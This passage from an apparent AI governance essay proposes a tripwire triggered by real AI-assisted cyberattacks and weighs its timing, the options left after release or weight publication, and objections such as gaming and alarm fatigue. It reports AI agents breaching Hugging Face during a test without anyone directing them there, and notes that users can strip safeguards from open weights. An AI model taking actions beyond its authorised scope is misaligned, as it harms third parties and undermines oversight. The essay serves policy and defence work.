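Stage 1 would have started at Anthropic in late September 2025 and at other companies in mid-November, about 12 weeks before OpenAI first treated a model as High. OpenAI would have gained little, since it announced only four weeks later that it would plan as though each new model could reach that level. Anthropic might have gained more because it had no cyber threshold. The rule would have required it to repeat its tests with software like the attackers' about six months before it announced Mythos Preview.

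Stage 2 would have come in July 2026, more than five months after the High rating. That date depends on counting the Hugging Face breach, which involved no criminal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The breach counts because the tripwire is about what models can do, regardless of who started them. Without it, the cases in the table would not have triggered Stage 2 until Google reported exploit_agent in November, because Anthropic investigated both GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters case. Stage 2 would have come far too late to substitute for testing. It would have been more useful at a company that disputed its test results or had not tested its models properly.

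The Stage 1 alarm could also count as false, since the GTG-1002 campaign arguably fell short of Tier 2. In that case, the rule would have required Anthropic to run a round of tests and perhaps caused a short delay, which seems a reasonable burden for checking.

This exercise is a weak test, because it is easy to write a rule that works on cases you already know. Small changes to the rule also make a large difference to the result. A slightly looser indicator would have included the August 2025 extortion, and the tripwire would have gone off publicly three months earlier. A rule that required a second organisation to verify each case would have excluded GTG-1002, since nobody outside Anthropic could check the main evidence. A company that adopted the tripwire now and kept a public log of the cases it accepted and rejected would have a much better test in 2027.

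### What a company can still do after release

The same alarm leaves a company with fewer options once a model is out, and very few once its weights are public.

| Action | Before release | After release on the company's servers | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, but customers lose a product they depend on | No |
| Limit it to vetted users | Yes | Yes, but users keep the exploits they have already made | No |
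| Train it to refuse | Yes | Yes, in an updated version | Users can keep the old version or undo the training |
| Add filters and ban accounts | Can prepare them | Yes, often quickly | Only on the developer's own service |
| Observe real misuse | No, except by its own staff and testers | Yes, with gaps | Only on the developer's own service |

Developers can take the most effective measures before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model, Mythos Preview, to a handpicked group of companies. OpenAI was then preparing a similar limited release of a cybersecurity product. OpenAI also used the weeks before Astra's release to strengthen its safeguards. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

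An alarm from real attacks can come before a model's release only if it concerns an earlier model, a competitor's model or an escape during testing. Stage 1 of the tripwire therefore holds back the next model instead of withdrawing the current one. At that point the company can still use every option in the first column.

After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its filters and ask more users to verify their identity. These measures hinder defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

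A developer can't recall published weights, because every download is a complete working copy that the developer can't delete, update or even count. Google DeepMind's framework notes that releasing weights may also let people remove the safeguards a model was trained with. If a tripwire goes off a month after publication, the developer can still warn defenders, stop hosting the model and hold back its successor. But the last useful moment for an open-weight developer to act on an alarm is just before it uploads the files, so it has to rely on evidence from attacks that used other companies' models.

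### Objections and replies

A tripwire based on real attacks goes off only after somebody gets hurt. That is a decisive objection for pandemic weapons, and no company should wait for an attack before adding safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a footnote saying that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before they have ever happened. The first victims of cyberattacks, however, usually suffer much less harm than the frameworks aim to prevent. GTG-1002's handful of break-ins, for example, fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A tripwire set at this lower level can prevent the larger harm, as long as it only supplements tests before release and never delays a safeguard that those tests already justify.

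Companies might also game the rule. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A tripwire creates the same incentive. A company could search less thoroughly for misuse, or decide that a criminal was in charge merely because they clicked "approve".

Counting cases from outsiders makes this harder, and so does the deadline, because an investigation still unfinished by then triggers action. A first stage that requires little of the company also weakens the incentive to hide a case. But a determined company could still avoid acting by arguing that cases don't count, unless an independent reviewer can read the records behind the cases it rejects. Williams and Freund raise a similar concern about Anthropic's current policy, which lets the company set its own goals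 and judge its own progress.

Criminals have some reason to avoid setting off the tripwire, since they could lose access to a good model if they do. They might hide their use of AI or run the last few steps by hand. But a group that holds back gives up the benefits of using AI fully, while any other group can still set off the tripwire, so restraint is unlikely to become common. To impress customers, some criminals may exaggerate how much they used AI. Requiring direct evidence excludes most of these claims, but it also misses some real cases where the attackers removed the evidence.

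Alarm fatigue is a serious problem, because people who keep receiving false alarms learn to ignore them. OpenAI staff saw an alert 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. A few tripwires with strict evidence rules help more than many loose ones. An automatic pause that someone must actively stop also helps, because it takes effect even if a tired employee does nothing. The company should record how each alarm turned out. If nine out of ten are false, it should tighten the rule openly instead of letting staff quietly disregard it.

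Fixed rules also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its current policy still doesn't specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A tripwire for automated intrusion could become outdated too. Within a year or two, such attacks may be so common that another case reveals nothing new. The company would then need a higher level, perhaps the use of new zero-days against hardened systems. It can review the rule every six months, but a new level should apply only to later cases, so that the company can't dismiss an alarm by raising the level.
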